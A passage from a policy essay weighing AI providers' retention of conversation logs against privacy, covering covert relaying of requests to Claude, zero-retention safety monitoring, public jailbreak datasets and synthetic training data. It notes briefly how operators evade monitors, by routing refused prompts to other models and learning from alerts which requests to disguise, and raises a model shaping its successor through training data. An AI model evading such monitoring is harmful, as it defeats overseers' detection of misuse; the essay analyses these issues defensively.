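Retention can also include data from people who never agreed to it. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did something similar. The people who wrote those requests thought they were using a different company's model, so they had no reason to read Anthropic's terms. Some of the forwarded conversations contained names, email addresses and company data, and one contained live credentials for a Russian government database. But the case also supports retention, because Anthropic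 used its records to uncover the practice.

Both companies have since looked for a compromise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's policy. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In both systems, customers can keep their conversations in storage they control, and automated monitors look for patterns across many requests.

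In the meantime, Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary zero data retention on its Fable models, according to its *Covered Models*. The real-time classifiers still run, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse.

These systems preserve much of the automated monitoring but make it harder to discover new harms. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. That may be enough to suspend an account, but they couldn't learn from it what was new about an attack. An automated monitor may also miss a pattern that nobody designed it to detect.

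Who receives the alert also matters. A bank will want to know if its key has been stolen, and can investigate using its own records. But if the customer is a relay like the chikungunya platform, an alert could help it learn which requests to disguise. OpenAI receives its own limited signal and can act on it, and both companies restrict zero data retention to approved customers. These checks can fail, since the relay's users reached Claude through approved partners.

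### What could replace the logs

**Conversations that people agree to share** are most useful for supplying harmless examples and setting thresholds, and researchers already use public collections such as WildChat for both. OpenAI also lets API customers share their inputs and outputs to help with evaluation and training. WildTeaming found some jailbreaks in shared chats too, but people planning a crime are presumably less willing to share theirs. If 20% of ordinary users shared their chats and only 2% of attackers did, attacks would be about ten times rarer in the shared data than in live traffic.

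Consent also has to come from the person whose messages are shared. OpenAI's API customers choose whether to share data for a whole project or organisation, so someone using a company's chatbot may not know that the company has agreed. Consent does little to address the concern that a model could influence its successor, because the shared conversations still contain the old model's replies unless the provider replaces them.

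Jailbreaks that people have posted publicly can supply attack examples and test sets. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, weekly retraining with such jailbreaks kept a detector up to date, even when people had labelled only the first month's prompts. Public jailbreaks are much less useful for building safeguards against fraud or espionage, because someone like the Moscow procurement manager has no reason to post their methods on a forum. A provider also can't learn from them which attacks people are keeping private.

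Companies can share what they learn with one another, which mainly helps investigators recognise operators and discover new harms. After the dating-app case, Anthropic published web domains, a network address and app package names, and privately gave other AI companies details of how the studio had used their models. Another provider could search its accounts for the same signs, but it couldn't use a list of domains to train a classifier to recognise deceptive messages.

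Sharing was particularly valuable in the chikungunya case because the prompts that Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model, and only that competitor could have had records of the answers. Even so, the operator soon returned. Sharing can't help when someone runs a model on their own computers, as one researcher did alongside Claude while developing software to suppress air defences.

If every provider adopted a no-retention rule, they would have little to share beyond account details and classifier scores. Sharing full conversations would worsen the privacy problem because more companies would hold them. Lists of domains and network addresses are less sensitive, although an address may belong to someone whose computer or account an attacker has taken over.

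### Does a summary avoid using the log?

Investigators can also turn an incident into a written rule or a set of synthetic examples. Anthropic's account of the procurement case is detailed enough for this. In the emails, the manager presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation, asked for delivery to Russia and went through suppliers in China or Hong Kong. A language model could write thousands of similar requests, as well as harmless ones from real research buyers. Peng and colleagues showed that a single jailbreak can be enough to generate useful training data. A good description might work nearly as well for other kinds of misuse, but they didn't test that.

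Summaries can replace logs for reporting a harm and supplying attack examples. They can't be used to set a threshold, because they don't show how ordinary users write. They would also make a poor test set, since the examples would contain only what the investigator noticed. Someone has to read the original conversation before writing a summary, which is possible if logs are excluded from all training but usually not if they aren't retained.

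Whether material derived from excluded logs is acceptable depends on why the logs were excluded. If the reason is privacy, a guideline such as "check purchases that hide the final buyer" reveals nothing about the person whose conversation led to it, but a synthetic copy that changes the names and keeps the story may still reveal a lot. A provider that rewrote 10,000 logs one by one and trained on the results would technically comply with an exclusion rule but defeat much of its purpose.

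Someone who objects to a company learning anything from their conversations would also object to the written rule. They would need the company to retain no conversations, and even then it could still learn from classifier scores.

If the worry is that a model will shape its successor, summaries can remove the old model's wording and let a person decide which lessons to pass on. But providers often use language models to write both the summaries and the synthetic examples. If Claude summarises a conversation and then writes a thousand variations of it, the training data may contain more of Claude's habits than the original log did. Having people write the summaries and an unrelated model write the examples would reduce this problem, but it would take more labour and might lower quality.

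A provider could strengthen the exclusion by keeping the original conversations away from the model that writes the examples, and by having someone check that each description can't be traced to a particular user. It could also require every new rule to draw on several unrelated accounts. This last requirement would protect privacy best, but would work badly for rare and serious misuse, where a provider may have only one case to learn from.
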